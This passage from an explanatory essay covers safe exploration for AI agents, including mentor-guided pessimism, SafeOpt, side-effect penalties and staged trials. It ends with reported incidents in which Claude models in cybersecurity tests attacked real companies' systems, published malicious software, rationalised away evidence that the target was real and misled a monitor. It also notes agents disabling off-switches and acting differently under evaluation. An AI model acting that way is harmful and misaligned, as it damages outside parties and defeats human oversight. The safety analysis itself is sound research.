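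The proof by Cohen and colleagues uses a perfect-reward copy instead of a zero-reward one. If an agent tries some sequence of actions only a limited number of times, we can describe an environment that matches everything it has seen but in which one more attempt would bring perfect reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that environment too, so it has to keep trying the sequence. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand attempts and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving ten thousand.

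An agent can give up this guarantee without being pessimistic. Cohen and colleagues describe a choice between an action that always pays 0.5 and another that pays nothing until some unknown date, then 1 at every step after that. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes. An agent that maximizes expected reward tries the second action early on. If it still pays nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will falls to 1 in 103, and the agent stops trying. By contrast, the pessimistic chemistry agent refused a reaction that had a 90% chance of working.

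Cohen and colleagues also built an agent called Mentee, which maximizes expected reward but leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to ask the mentor for help when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares dispensed rewards, and others were traps that gave a penalty of 30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves. It asked for help on about 7% of steps.

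This is encouraging, because the mentor was bad at finding rewards and only had to know what to avoid. But the mentor knew the location of every trap, and no chemist has comparable knowledge of untried reactions. Mentee's safety guarantee also covers only its exploration, so when it acts for itself, it may still walk into a trap it failed to predict.

### Later designs

Ebtekar and Cohen replaced the worst-case rule with a simpler one. Their agent maximizes expected reward but treats a reward of −*L* as possible, for some large *L*, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it predicts that a change could bring a large loss but little gain. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability *p* to receiving −*L* forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*, so with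 *L* = 999 a probability of 0.2% is enough for the mentor to take over.

A mentor also takes over at random for short periods, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does. The chance of such a period starting is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

In the chemistry example, this rule lets the agent distinguish a poor yield from a disaster. If the third world-model predicts −999 instead of 0, the 2% chance of losing the laboratory is enough to stop the agent. If that model were ruled out, the agent would accept the remaining risk of a poor yield and run the reaction. In the full theory, however, the agent always gives some weight to models in which a particular new event brings −*L* forever, and it gives more weight to those in which the event is simpler.

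Ebtekar and Cohen improve on the earlier guarantees in two ways. They allow several mentors and show how quickly the agent catches up with the best of them. Its regret after *T* steps grows slightly faster than *T*^(2/3), so its average loss per step shrinks to zero. They also prove that the agent, when acting for itself, is never the first to cause a given event if *L* is at least 2^(*K* + *C*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and *C* is a constant.

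Protecting against an event that takes ten more bits to describe therefore requires an *L* about a thousand times larger. Ebtekar and Cohen's upper limit on the number of safety takeovers grows in proportion to *L*, and their limit on lost performance grows roughly with its square. The actual number of takeovers and loss of performance may be far lower. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether some value of *L* gives an acceptable balance on real tasks. Their agent is not computable in its current form.

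They also describe the loss more openly than the 2020 paper does. Their agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so some harmless actions are unavailable to it. The protection also blocks outcomes that require superhuman performance no mentor can reach. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that these mentors are safe.

Cohen's other work in this period also ties the agent to people's behavior. As Ebtekar and Cohen summarize it, a 2022 design imitates a person and refuses to act when it does not know what that person would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, describes an agent that maximizes reward while staying close to a policy a person has demonstrated. In all these designs someone other than the agent has to act first, so in a laboratory a chemist still has to run the truly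 new experiments.

### Lava and gold

Worst-case planning can also protect an agent that understands its surroundings but is unsure what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who tests a robot on maps with dirt, grass and a target. The designer writes a reward function for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. It works well on those maps, but the robot later encounters lava, which the designer had not considered.

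The designer wrote the reward function for maps that had no lava, and the robot treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted. Any reward function that would have led to equally good behavior on those maps remains plausible, whether it gives lava a positive, negative or zero reward.

Despite this uncertainty, the robot may still drive through lava. If it thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, the expected reward is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will cross the lava when that is the shortest route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample several plausible reward functions and plan for the worst of them. On test maps that were 5% lava, this robot reliably avoided the lava when its sensors could identify each terrain, whereas a robot that literally followed the written reward often drove into it.

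The results were similar when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava sensor. The robot did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target, so the robot couldn't tell that the square was new.

The robot's behavior also depended on the baseline it used for uncertain rewards. When it measured them against its starting position, it tended to stay there if the rewards were very uncertain. When it measured them against the average of its training runs, it looked for a route similar to those it had taken before. The second baseline worked better, probably because most test maps had such a route. A research agent often has no familiar route to its goal, because it is trying to make something nobody has made before.

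Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" if none had appeared in training. Until someone explains the difference, the robot can't tell that gold is good and lava is bad, since either might be worth +10 or −10. The researchers expect that the robot will have to ask the designer about such cases.

The choice of cautious rule also matters. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the goal as choosing actions whose possible rewards have low variance. Suppose an unfamiliar square might be worth 5 or 50, and every familiar square is worth 1. A worst-case planner takes the unfamiliar square because even its lowest possible reward is higher than 1, but a planner that strongly penalizes variance avoids it.

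### Can a pessimist do science?

In a comment on Cohen's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls it an underrated point that avoiding an existential catastrophe may in some sense only require AI systems not to do "crazy high-impact things in new situations". Risk aversion, as in Cohen's design, is one way to achieve this, and Shah notes that inverse reward design gets its safety in the same way. But Shah doubts that a method with no information about human values can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other AI methods. At a safe β, the agent might always defer to its mentor.

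Shah's argument supports caution about actions that are both new and high-impact. The pessimistic agent's caution is much broader and extends to new actions with almost no impact, such as testing a small flask of ethyl lactate. In the chemistry example, the agent rejected a trial because it could lose 0.004.

In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, Roger Dearnaley argues that an AI able to do research must hold several conflicting hypotheses, update them on evidence, and find experiments that can distinguish them and are safe and cheap enough to run. By this standard, the chemistry agent at β = 0.95 is a poor scientist, because its rule gives it no reason to run an available experiment that would distinguish its three hypotheses.

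Dearnaley thinks an AI that estimates the risk of an experiment should lean toward the hypotheses under which the experiment turns out worst. It should also generally stay where its models are reliable, with cautious experimentation as an exception. But Dearnaley does not think it should usually expect the worst imaginable result. An agent with a mistaken model will tend to do about as well as one that acts at random, and someone who guesses on a test with five options per question, for example, scores about 20%, not zero.

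We can apply this milder pessimism to the chemistry example by tripling the weights of the two bad models, to 0.24 and 0.06, which leaves 0.70 for the good one. Running one trial and then using whichever reaction is better is then worth 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.496 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.749. That is more than 0.5, so the agent runs the trial. It would refuse if losing the laboratory also caused outside damage worth more than about 4, on a scale where perfect reward forever is worth 1. Tripling is an arbitrary choice, but under any rule of this kind the decision depends on how large a disaster would be, whereas under the rule based on β it depends only on whether the disaster is likely enough to enter the set.

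Dearnaley goes further in a later comment, arguing that an AI that uses its models outside their valid range cannot do science reliably and so does not pose an existential risk. This conclusion is too strong. An agent could be good at most of chemistry but overconfident about one family of explosives. Ordinary mistakes would teach it to be more careful, but a catastrophe might leave no chance to learn. Some choices also offer no low-risk experiment, as in Heaven or Hell, where the only informative action may be fatal.

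A pessimistic agent can still be useful for research. It can find patterns in old data, choose well among known procedures, and build on what an adventurous mentor discovers. Its weakness is that it also refuses trials that could at worst waste a morning, even though refusing them adds almost no safety. To run those trials and still avoid the dangerous ones, an agent needs evidence about which untried experiments are safe. It might start with experiments it has already certified as safe and gradually move to less similar ones, or ask for help when a state is too different from those it knows.

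## Exploring outward from what is known to be safe

The result of one experiment can be evidence about a similar one that hasn't been tried. If a reaction stayed far below the danger limit at 60 °C, it will probably stay below it at 61 °C. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt, and many later methods build on it. An agent that uses SafeOpt can be the first to try something, whereas the pessimistic agents had to wait for a mentor to try it. But someone has to give the agent at least one safe experiment to start from and a limit on how much the danger can change between similar experiments.

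### How SafeOpt certifies an experiment

Suppose the chemistry agent is choosing how many grams of an additive to use in a reaction that gives off heat. After each run, it measures how much cooling power was left over. The chemist wants at least 1 kilowatt (kW) to spare. Starting from an amount that the chemist knows is safe, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It fits a model to the results so far. For every possible amount, the model gives a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true spare cooling with high probability.
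2. It certifies new amounts that are close enough to amounts it has already certified.
3. It picks one certified amount, either to enlarge the safe set or to improve the result.
4. It runs the experiment and adds the result to its data.

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts that similar inputs give similar results and becomes less certain farther from the data. In the second step, the agent certifies an amount *s* if it has already certified some amount *s*′ for which

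*l*(*s*′) − *L* × |*s* − *s*′| ≥ *h*.

Here *h* is the limit, 1 kW, *l*(*s*′) is the lower bound on the spare cooling at *s*′, and |*s* − *s*′| is the distance between the two amounts. *L*, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the spare cooling can change per gram. The agent takes the lowest value consistent with its data at *s*′, subtracts the largest possible drop between *s*′ and *s*, and checks that the remainder still meets the limit.

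Suppose the lower bound at 1 gram is 1.6 kW, which is 0.6 kW above the limit, and *L* is 2 kW per gram. The agent may then move 0.3 grams, because 1.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 1, which is the limit. If the spare cooling really falls by 1 kW per gram and the measurements are exact, the search goes as follows.

| Amount tested | Spare cooling | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 1.6 kW | 1.3 g |
| 1.3 g | 1.3 kW | 1.45 g |
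| 1.45 g | 1.15 kW | 1.525 g |
| 1.525 g | 1.075 kW | 1.563 g |

Each move halves the distance to 1.6 grams, where the spare cooling is exactly 1 kW, so the agent gets within 0.01 grams of that point in 6 moves. With a more cautious *L* of 4, it needs 15 moves. If measurement noise kept every lower bound 0.1 kW below the true value, the agent would approach 1.5 grams instead.

A high *L* can also stop the search. The original SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of options. If the amounts on the list are 0.1 grams apart and *L* is above 6, the first permitted move is too short to reach the next amount, so the agent never leaves its starting point.

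In the third step, SafeOpt considers certified experiments that might be the best in the safe set, and those that might allow the agent to certify something new if the result is as good as its upper bound. It runs the one whose result is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always picks the certified option with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes skipped poor options at the edge of the safe set, although testing them would have allowed the agent to certify better ones.

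They also tested SafeOpt on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. They wanted to find electrode settings that produced strong muscle activity, and they counted a response below a threshold as unsafe because bad settings are often painful. An ordinary Bayesian optimization algorithm soon chose unsafe settings, while SafeOpt safely explored much of the region it could reach.

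### An optimum behind a gap

Now suppose that the spare cooling stays below 1 kW between 1.6 and 2 grams and then recovers, because a larger dose makes the reaction take a cooler route. The best yield below 1.6 grams is 60%. At 2.5 grams the yield is 95%, with plenty of spare cooling.

SafeOpt never runs that experiment. To certify an amount above 2 grams from the safe amounts on the left, the agent would need a lower bound high enough to cover the whole distance. That bound would also certify the unsafe amounts in between, which can't happen if *L* and the bounds are correct. The agent therefore tests amounts closer and closer to 1.6 grams, and its best yield stays at 60% however long it runs.

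Sui and colleagues build this limit into their definition of success by comparing the agent only with the best result in a "reachable set". This set contains everything the agent could certify as safe by applying the rule repeatedly from its starting points, if it can learn each value to within some error ε. They prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt runs only safe experiments and comes within ε of that best result after a limited number of steps. By this standard, the agent with a 60% yield has no regret, although a safe experiment exists that would yield 95%.

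The experiments on random functions show the same effect. The unrestricted algorithm had negative regret because it found options better than any in the reachable set, but it also tried some unsafe ones.

Gaps like this exist in real chemistry. Methane burns in air when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the mixture, so processes at 3% and 20% methane can both be outside the flammable range, but raising the share from 3% to 20% passes through it. Engineers avoid the flammable range by first replacing much of the air with nitrogen. An agent that could vary only the methane could not safely go above the lower limit, while one that could also add nitrogen might find a safe route. Giving an agent more settings to adjust can therefore enlarge its reachable set, though it also gives the agent more to learn.

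A chemist could also run the 2.5-gram experiment once, which would give the agent a second starting point beyond the gap. Other methods search for the global optimum without this help. *GoSafe* (Baumann and colleagues, 2021) extended SafeOpt to do this, and *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version for larger problems. These methods need a way to return to safety when a trial starts to go wrong.

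### The regret that safety adds

An agent can lose reward even when no gap separates the safe options, because it takes time to certify that the best one is safe. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) calculates a limit on this loss for a simple kind of bandit problem, a repeated choice in which one choice does not affect which options exist later. In this version, both the reward and the safety measure change linearly with the action, but the agent does not know the coefficients. The safe actions form a single connected region, so there is no gap to cross, and the lost reward, called regret, is measured against the best of all the safe actions.

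The agent first takes random actions from a small set that is safe for any plausible coefficients. It then picks the most promising action that it can certify as safe. The required length of the first phase grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the safety gap, the distance between the best safe action and the limit. Halving the gap makes the phase about four times as long.

If Δ is positive and known, regret after *T* steps grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, as it does without a safety constraint. If Δ is zero or unknown, Amani and colleagues prove only that regret grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3). After a million steps, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(2/3) is 10,000. The average loss per step shrinks toward zero in both cases, but the guaranteed rate is slower in the second.

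A laboratory could realistically face a safety gap near zero, since a reaction may be most productive just below the temperature at which it becomes dangerous. Amani and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the extra regret. The regret formulas omit constants, which may matter more than the exponents if a laboratory can run only 300 experiments. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), by the same three researchers, proved the first bounds of this kind for problems modeled with Gaussian processes, which need not be linear. There too, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

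### Cars, drones and Martian terrain

A moving robot faces a harder problem than the chemistry agent because each action changes the situation it acts in next. It has to learn how its actions affect its motion while staying safe. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) have the agent keep a set of plausible models of its motion. It follows only plans that are safe under every model in the set. Among those, it chooses optimistically, looking for plans that could be informative or rewarding under at least one model.

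Prajapat and colleagues tested this agent in simulations of a drone and a race car. One competing agent never updated its model. Another explored for the first 500 steps with the drone, or 1,000 with the car, before it pursued the task. Measured against an agent that knew the motion exactly, the new agent's total regret was about a tenth of the competitors'. It saved time by learning only what the task required. The guarantee still covers only plans connected to the initial safe ones. They write that "we cannot hope to discover disconnected safe policies" without running plans that may be unsafe.

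They also prove a minimum number of measurements that any method needs to come within a given error of the optimum. This minimum grows at least as fast as one over the square of the error, and much faster for some rougher functions. With four state variables and a common roughness setting, halving the error multiplies the minimum by about 12.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a conservative policy, which may come from old data or an imperfect simulator. The agent has a safety limit for each episode, such as the number of times it may hit an obstacle. Before each action, it adds its collisions so far to a pessimistic forecast of the collisions from taking that action and then following the conservative policy. For example, suppose the limit is 10 collisions and the agent has had 6. Ignoring the smaller weight on later collisions, the agent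 takes the action if the forecast is 3 more, but the conservative policy takes over if the forecast is 5 more.

Wendl and colleagues tested the agent on a real remote-controlled car that had to steer around three tires. Over five repetitions, it learned to earn about twice the reward of the conservative policy and stayed within its safety limit throughout training. This is good evidence that an agent can improve on a cautious starting policy without anyone demonstrating a better one. However, the limit applies to the expected total harm in an episode, so it does not rule out a single serious accident. That may be acceptable when the risk is bumping into a tire, but a laboratory where a fire could start would need a stricter limit.

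*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) applies the SafeOpt rule to a simulated Mars rover and adds the condition that a safe route must lead to each new place and back. The rover uses averages of nearby measurements instead of a Gaussian process, which greatly reduces the computation needed. On a map of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe, exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method. The new method earned an average reward of 0.981 afterward, compared with 0.567 for the earlier method, and entered no unsafe squares, compared with one.

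The paper's claim to certify nearly three times as many safe states as the earlier method is unreliable, because it reports 1,979 certified states on a grid of only 1,600 squares. Murali and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs more measurements. That trade is reasonable for a rover with a slow processor, but not for a chemistry laboratory, where an experiment may take a day and the computation a few seconds.

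### When nobody knows the limits

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on correct error bounds and a correct *L*, and in practice people rarely know either. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proven error bounds with a rule of thumb, commonly two standard deviations on either side of the prediction. These implementations may still work well, but they lose the guarantee.

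The original formula shows why people avoided it. Sui and colleagues set the bounds at √β standard deviations from the prediction, where

β = 2*B* + 300γ log³(*t*/δ).

*B* limits how large and irregular the unknown function can be, γ measures how much the experiments could reveal about it, *t* is the number of experiments, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. If *B* and γ are both 1 and δ is 5%, the bounds after 10 experiments are about 211 standard deviations from the prediction, so wide that an agent using them might never certify anything new as safe.

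Newer formulas give bounds only slightly wider than the rule of thumb, but they still need a value for *B*. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, as far as they know, nobody can yet derive such a value from ordinary engineering knowledge. In numerical experiments, setting *B* too low led to significant safety violations.

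Their alternative removes *B* from the safety rule. In Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, the agent certifies *s* if

*y* − *E* − *L* × |*s* − *s*′| ≥ *h*,

where *y* is the value it measured at *s*′ and *E* is the largest possible measurement error. If the agent measures 1.7 kW of spare cooling with an error of at most 0.1, it may again move 0.3 grams. The Gaussian process still helps to choose the next experiment, but a mistake in it can only waste time, because it no longer affects which experiments count as safe. If *L* and *E* are correct, safety is certain and not merely probable.

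In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues used this method to tune the steering of a self-driving Opel Astra on a test track. The car had to stay within 2 meters of its planned path and avoid turning sharply after a simulated disturbance. They chose *L* using expert knowledge and simulations. Tuning one setting over 15 trials improved performance by 70%, and the best value was close to the edge of the safe set. Tuning three settings over another 13 trials improved performance by about 28% from that run's starting point. The car stayed within both safety limits in both runs.

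These are useful gains from few trials, but the trials are weaker evidence of safety. Even if all 28 were independent, seeing no violations would be consistent with a violation rate as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. In 100 simulated runs of each setup, a version of SafeOpt that used the rule of thumb also caused no violations. The main advantage of the Lipschitz-only method is that an engineer can judge whether its assumptions are reasonable.

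Some researchers instead try to improve the model or its error bounds. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, learn the model's initial assumptions from data, since badly chosen ones can cause safety violations. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) proves a tighter error bound, which enlarges the region an agent can certify as safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* proposes using only the model's uncertainty, without *L*. This removes one unknown number but makes safety depend entirely on the model.

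An agent can easily underestimate *L* if it relies on data from the safe region. Many reactions give off about twice as much heat for every 10 °C rise in temperature. Suppose one gives off 1 kW at 60 °C and the equipment can remove 4 kW, so the reaction becomes unsafe above 80 °C. Near 60 °C, the heat output rises by only about 0.07 kW per degree. If the agent uses that slope as *L*, it will certify temperatures up to 103 °C, where the reaction gives off about 20 kW. The slope at 80 °C is about 0.28 kW per degree, which would limit the first move to about 11 degrees and keep it safe. But the agent cannot measure that slope without approaching the limit, so it has to get the number from theory, a simulation or someone else's experiments.

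When an agent is choosing between molecules, there may be no usable *L*. Molecules with identical fingerprints can differ greatly in potency, and no finite *L* can account for a difference between molecules whose measured distance is zero. Even with a better distance measure, *L* would have to be so high near any activity cliff that the agent could try almost nothing beyond what it already knows is safe. Expanding from known safe points therefore suits temperatures, doses and flow rates much better than the search for new molecules, where laboratories may have to learn from failed experiments which ones are feasible.

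This approach also requires the danger to give some measurable warning. Spare cooling capacity shrinks gradually, so the agent can see the limit approaching, but a compound that explodes when someone scrapes it from a flask may look normal until then. A lower bound based on past measurements would not protect against that explosion, though making only a few milligrams would limit the damage.

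## Testing where mistakes can be undone

If a few milligrams of a new compound explode behind a shield, the chemist loses a vial and an hour. An agent doesn't need to predict such an explosion, because the laboratory can recover from it. This suggests that an agent could be cautious about irreversible changes without avoiding harmless things just because they are new.

### Exploring with a way back

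Moldovan and Abbeel turned this idea into a rule in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). They start from how people learn risky skills. A novice flying a model helicopter lifts it just off the ground and sets it down again, staying low enough to land safely if the motor stops, and skiers avoid a valley that has no lift out.

In the rule, the agent has a home state, and someone may recall it at a random moment. It may follow an exploration plan only if

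average probability of getting home from *S* ≥ δ.

*S* is the agent's state when the recall comes, and δ is the chance of return the designer requires, such as 0.98. The average is over every environment the agent considers possible. Within this limit, the agent earns a bonus for visiting places it knows little about, so it seeks out those it can probably return from.

The agent must have a single plan for returning that works even though the agent doesn't know which world is the true one. Suppose a spill needs either acid or base to neutralize it, the two are equally likely, and the wrong one ruins the bench. A remedy certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which it is, so its chance of recovery is only 50%.

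This requirement makes the problem very hard to solve exactly. With 30 unknown yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion possible worlds, and the agent needs a plan out and a plan back that do well across all of them. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is NP-hard, and computer scientists generally consider NP-hard problems infeasible to solve exactly at large scale.

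The approximation replaces the many possible worlds with one average world and subtracts a penalty for every step whose outcome is uncertain. The agent then solves two ordinary planning problems, first finding the best way home from each state and then the most informative exploration plan that still meets the limit. The estimate never overstates the chance of return, but it can be too pessimistic. In one example, the real risk of getting stuck was 20%, and the approximation estimated it at 40%.

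The test used a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometers of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily enter a crater it could never leave. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
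| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety rule learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution about traps therefore helped the rover learn more, at least on this map. The rover that accepted a 30% risk learned nearly five times as much as the one that accepted 2%, and a rover allowed no risk could not explore at all.

### Penalizing what an action closes off

A strict duty to return to the starting state would end chemistry, since reagents rarely un-react. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues illustrate the problem with an omelette in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). A robot that must always be able to restore the starting state can't break eggs, however much someone wants the omelette. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

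reward − λ × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the state after the agent's action, *s*′ is the state it would be in if it had done nothing at that step, *d* measures the side effect, and λ sets how heavily side effects count. Their measure, relative reachability, is

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*N*) × sum over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s*′, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0).

*N* is the number of states, and *R*(*s*, *x*) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it never can. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. A discounted version also counts delays.

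Suppose the laboratory can be in 1,000 conditions. Testing a small flask of ethyl lactate uses some solvent and dirties the glass, but the agent can order more solvent and wash the flask. It can still reach every condition, so the penalty without discounting is 0 and the agent runs a test that a novelty-averse agent would refuse. Permanently fouling the only large reactor might make 400 conditions unreachable, which would give a penalty of 0.4.

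The same measure can block useful research. It penalizes dissolving a laboratory's only fragment of a meteorite for analysis, because that rules out every later experiment on the fragment, even if the laboratory has it for that analysis. The designer also has to leave the agent's record of results out of the list of conditions. Otherwise the measure penalizes every experiment, because the laboratory can't return to a state in which the result is unknown.

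"Doing nothing" isn't always a harmless comparison either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road that would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no added penalty for spilling coffee in it. Similarly, if an agent controls the cooling of a hot reaction, doing nothing would wreck the reactor, so the agent wouldn't be penalized for wrecking it in other ways.

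### When a discovery counts as a side effect

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, measures an agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designers may have written the wrong reward function. If the agent keeps its ability to do many different things, it has probably also kept its ability to do what they really wanted. The agent maximizes

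*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × [ sum of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| ] / [ sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) ],

where *R* is the reward for its task, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most it could go on to earn for some other goal *i* after action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The other goals can be random. In five small grid worlds, an agent that planned ahead with 30 random goals avoided every side effect the researchers had set up.

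Suppose the chemistry agent's other goals are making a dye, a drug and a plastic, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing now. Testing ethyl lactate takes an hour and lowers one of these values to 9.9. With λ at 0.67, the setting Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.1/30, or about 0.002, so even a small reward justifies the test.

Now suppose a starting material will decompose overnight, and the agent expects a reaction today to turn it into a catalyst that raises the value of the drug goal from 10 to 50. The penalty is 0.67 × 40/30, or about 0.89. If the reward for making the catalyst is 0.5, the agent lets the material decompose, because the reaction, though harmless, would change too much of what the agent could do. If the material were stable, the penalty would be small, because the agent could still make the catalyst tomorrow.

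Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalize gains, because an agent about to be switched off can increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by disabling the switch. In their tests, agents penalized only for losses did disable it, while the planning agent penalized for all change did not. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all change can also impede desirable change. The formula penalizes finding a new catalyst for the same reason it penalizes disabling an off-switch, since both expand what the agent can do. Penalizing only losses and protecting the off-switch separately may be better for a research agent.

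The setting of λ also matters. When λ was above 1, Turner's agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and with it any chance of reaching other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Like the safety limit for the remote-controlled car, this limit could still allow one catastrophe.

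### Small, staged and simulated trials

A laboratory can also make the trial itself easier to recover from. Suppose one untried catalyst from the earlier example, with a 10% chance of working, also has a 10% chance of exploding. At full scale, an explosion could destroy the laboratory, and the trial is not worth running if the damage to others exceeds about 250 units. But the agent could first spend a week testing a few milligrams, where an explosion would break only a vial. It would then expect 0.1 × 495 + 0.9 × 99 = 138.6 units, compared with 139.1 for a full-scale trial with no danger. The small test keeps almost all the value of exploring, as long as its result holds at full scale.

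A result from a small test may not hold at a larger scale. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the surface, so each liter has a tenth as much surface to lose heat through. A reaction that stays cool in a vial can therefore overheat in a tank. Chemists scale up in stages and measure the heat at each one. This preserves most of the value of the final process, and the main drawback is the extra time it takes.

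Simulation lets an agent fail thousands of times using only computing time. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous and a simulator catches 9, the share of dangerous candidates among the rest falls from 1% to about 0.1%. In the catalyst example, that raises the acceptable damage to others about tenfold. However, the candidate it misses may be dangerous because of a mechanism nobody knew to program, which more runs of the same simulator would not reveal.

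For software agents, the equivalent of a small vial is an isolated computer. The agent can delete files or attack a dummy server, and staff then restore a saved copy. This is more realistic than a simulation because the software is real, but agents may behave differently there than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

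Some experiments can't be made reversible. Researchers can't take back a published method once others have copied it, and an organism released in small numbers may reproduce and spread.

### Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

Isolating a test protects outsiders only as long as the isolation works. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, disclosed in July, in which the company's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used a leaked password or key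 to enter a real company's database.

The model could recognize evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said the system was real at only 1% of its steps. For a second model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was investigating whether the internet was real.

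It was reasonable to discount signs of reality somewhat, since the instructions described a simulation. But even if the instructions justified 99% confidence in a simulation, seven independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would raise the chance that the setting was real to 56%. The second model instead settled on the theory that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. An agent with this theory can explain away any sign of reality, because a perfect replica would look exactly like the original.

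The agent should then consider what happens if the theory is wrong. If attacking a real company does 1,000 times as much harm as finishing the exercise does good, the attack is justified only when the chance that the company is real is below about 0.1%. Mythos 5 did not reason this way. In replays where it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

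Stronger evidence that the target was real, added just before the model committed to publishing the package, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often. A plain statement that the server was on the public internet did stop it from using its original route. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when given right before the next action, and 40% when given three turns earlier.

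Recognizing that a target is real may also not be enough to stop an agent from attacking it. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.

Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. The setting was unfamiliar, but the models treated it as another familiar exercise. An agent that avoids novelty would have been no safer if it had also mistaken the setting for a familiar one. A monitor can't rely on the agent's own account either. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. Given the results with separate copies, it may help to show a monitor the raw evidence without the agent's explanation. Engineers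 can also block the connection, whatever the agent believes.

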